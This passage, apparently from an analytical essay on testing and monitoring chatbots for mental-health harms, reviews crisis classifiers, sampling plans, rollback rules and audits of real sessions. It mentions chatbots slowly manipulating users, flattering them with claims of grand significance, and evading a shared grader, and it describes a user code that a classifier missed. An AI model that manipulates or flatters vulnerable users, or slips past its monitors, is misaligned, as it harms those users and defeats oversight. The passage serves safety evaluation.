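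The reduction in harm could be much smaller than the reduction in failures. Suppose that 10 of every 100 failures are slow manipulation, and that each of these does ten times as much harm as each of the other 90. If the classifier catches all of the other 90 but none of the slow manipulation, it stops 90% of failures but only 47% of the harm.

The classifier also interrupts good sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session, it would wrongly intervene in about 100,000 sessions a day while stopping 9,000 failures. If the rate were 0.1% per reply and each session had ten replies, it would disrupt about a million good sessions a day.

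### What published safeguards achieve

Most published figures are for a related but different task, detecting that the user is in distress. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a specialised filter from their employer, Verily, with general-purpose tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system from the company Sword Health that tracks risk through a whole conversation.

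| Safeguard | Tested on | Crises caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99% | 0.8% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | The same | 76% | 24% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | The same | 42% | 0.1% |
| Verily filter | 794 messages written by people | 98% | 14% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | The same | 91% | 11% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | The same | 88% | 10% |
| Sword Health system | Synthetic conversations | 92% | 15% |

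The results depend heavily on which messages are tested. OpenAI's tool caught more than twice the share of crises in the second set as in the first, while the Verily filter's false alarm rate rose from under 1% to 14%. At that rate, if 2% of messages came from people in crisis, only about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

A false alarm does less damage if the safeguard adjusts the chatbot's response instead of blocking it. When Sword Health's system confirms a risk, it gives the chatbot instructions for responding. With these instructions, the share of responses that psychologists judged suitable rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for a smaller open model. On average, though, the system first flagged a risk 1.9 turns later than the psychologists did. OpenAI takes a similar approach in ChatGPT by rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI accepts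 some false positives because a stricter detector would miss too many of these rare conversations.

The best evidence from real use comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Slingshot AI of its mental health chatbot, Ash. A model judge searched 20,000 randomly chosen sessions for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of the sessions the judge flagged. Clinicians reviewed the other flagged sessions and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, the classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the judge found.

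Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. A screen can therefore fail often without much harm if the model behaves well. This is a reason to test the model without the screen. In one conversation, a user explained a private code of shapes and colours for degrees of suicidal thinking, and the classifier did not respond when the user later wrote only in that code.

Judging the chatbot's reply is harder than spotting a crisis. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that three large models largely agreed on which messages contained a crisis but disagreed on how well the chatbot had responded. A smaller model trained for the task detected 92% of the crises.

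Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a screen that checks replies. A language model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply encourages self-harm, and fixed rules approved by two clinicians turn the answers into a decision. When the language model is unsure, the rules assume the worst. The screen raised false crisis alarms 48% of the time, compared with 28% for an ordinary model judge. After a revision, it blocked replies to 16% of borderline but mostly harmless prompts, up from 6%. The clinicians saw the drawbacks of assuming the worst and chose to keep the policy.

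Catching harms that build up over several turns requires a detector that takes earlier turns into account. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that add up risk over a session. When their thresholds were set to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a benchmark, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of about 1,000 ordinary chats. With a threshold taken from a different dataset, one detector flagged every ordinary chat in a sample of 120.

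None of these results shows how many of a chatbot's own threats or manipulative sessions a screen would catch. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype that warns the user about manipulation instead of blocking the reply. It names the kind of pressure in the latest message, highlights earlier replies that used it, and keeps a running count. This could reveal a pattern that builds slowly, but a user who has come to trust the chatbot can dismiss the warning.

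### Tightening the test and rolling back

The military's switching rules made inspection stricter after repeated failures. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a simpler scheme that Romboski proposed in 1969, in which one rejected batch triggers the tightened plan and one accepted batch ends it. If P_N and P_T are the chances of passing the normal and tightened plans, the long-run share of batches that pass is:

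P_T ÷ (1 − P_N + P_T)

A lab could use the 63,000-session plan with two failures allowed as its normal test, then allow no failures after an update is rejected. If every update failed in 1 session in 20,000, the normal plan alone would pass 39% of them, and this switching scheme would pass about 7%. If every update had a failure rate at the AQL, the scheme would pass 95%. The scheme doesn't require testing more sessions, but it provides this protection only over a series of updates.

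An automatic rollback rule applies the same idea to a model already in use. Its threshold needs to account for how often the lab checks. Suppose the lab withdrew a model whenever a block of 63,000 sessions contained three or more severe failures. A model at the AQL would trigger this rule in 2.6% of blocks. But at 1 million sessions a day there are about 16 blocks, so the lab would have about a 34% chance of withdrawing it on the first day.

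A better rule for a full release might be to grade a random sample of 200,000 sessions each day and roll back if people confirm nine or more severe failures. A model at the AQL would have about a 1 in 12 chance of being rolled back by mistake over a year. A model at the lot tolerance would trigger the rule on the first day more than 99% of the time, but it would still have failed about 10,000 people by the end of that day. Reviewers would also need to check about 200 false alarms a day.

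The lab also needs a safe version to restore and the authority to act on the rule without a meeting. It should keep some users on the old model for comparison, so that the effects of a frightening news story aren't mistaken for a fault in the new one. It must also be able to switch back quickly. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, and in that time a model at the lot tolerance with 100 million sessions a day would fail severely another 10,000 times.

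### What monitoring sees and misses

The strongest argument for monitoring is that it can find failures that occur in actual use, with real users, real tools and uses people have invented since launch. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general-purpose models scored close to 100% on two standard safety tests, but their audit of real sessions found three cases of self-harm without crisis resources. Monitoring can also show whether a repair worked. OpenAI estimated from real traffic that its October 2025 update cut undesired replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%.

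But a short stage can't reveal a slow harm. Suppose the damage takes four weeks to appear and each user has ten sessions a week. In that time, 750 users would supply 30,000 sessions, but the 40 sessions from each user are far from independent. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the lab would need about 380,000 sessions from 9,500 users to get as much information as 30,000 independent sessions would provide. A model at the lot tolerance would fail severely about 38 times in those 380,000 sessions.

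Slow harms are also hard to see in any one message. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots described users or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. A monitor that flagged every such message would overwhelm its reviewers, but one that flagged only obviously dangerous replies might react only after the user believed these claims.

Complaints, like ratings, miss users who believe what the chatbot told them. The lab therefore has to inspect sessions that nobody complained about, which means reading private conversations. The intrusion is smaller if a model reads the sessions first and people see only the ones it flags, but the flagged sessions are often the most intimate. If users can opt out, the lab may miss sessions from the people it most needs to protect.

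Monitoring also can't undo a failure, whereas a fault the lab catches in simulated sessions harms no users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". As a result, the public never encountered the model's faults.

Testing both before release and during a staged release gives much better protection than either test alone if the two results are independent. A model at the lot tolerance with a 5% chance of passing each test should then pass both only once in 400 attempts. But if the lab uses the same grader both times and the grader doesn't recognise slow manipulation, a model that manipulates its users slowly could easily pass both.
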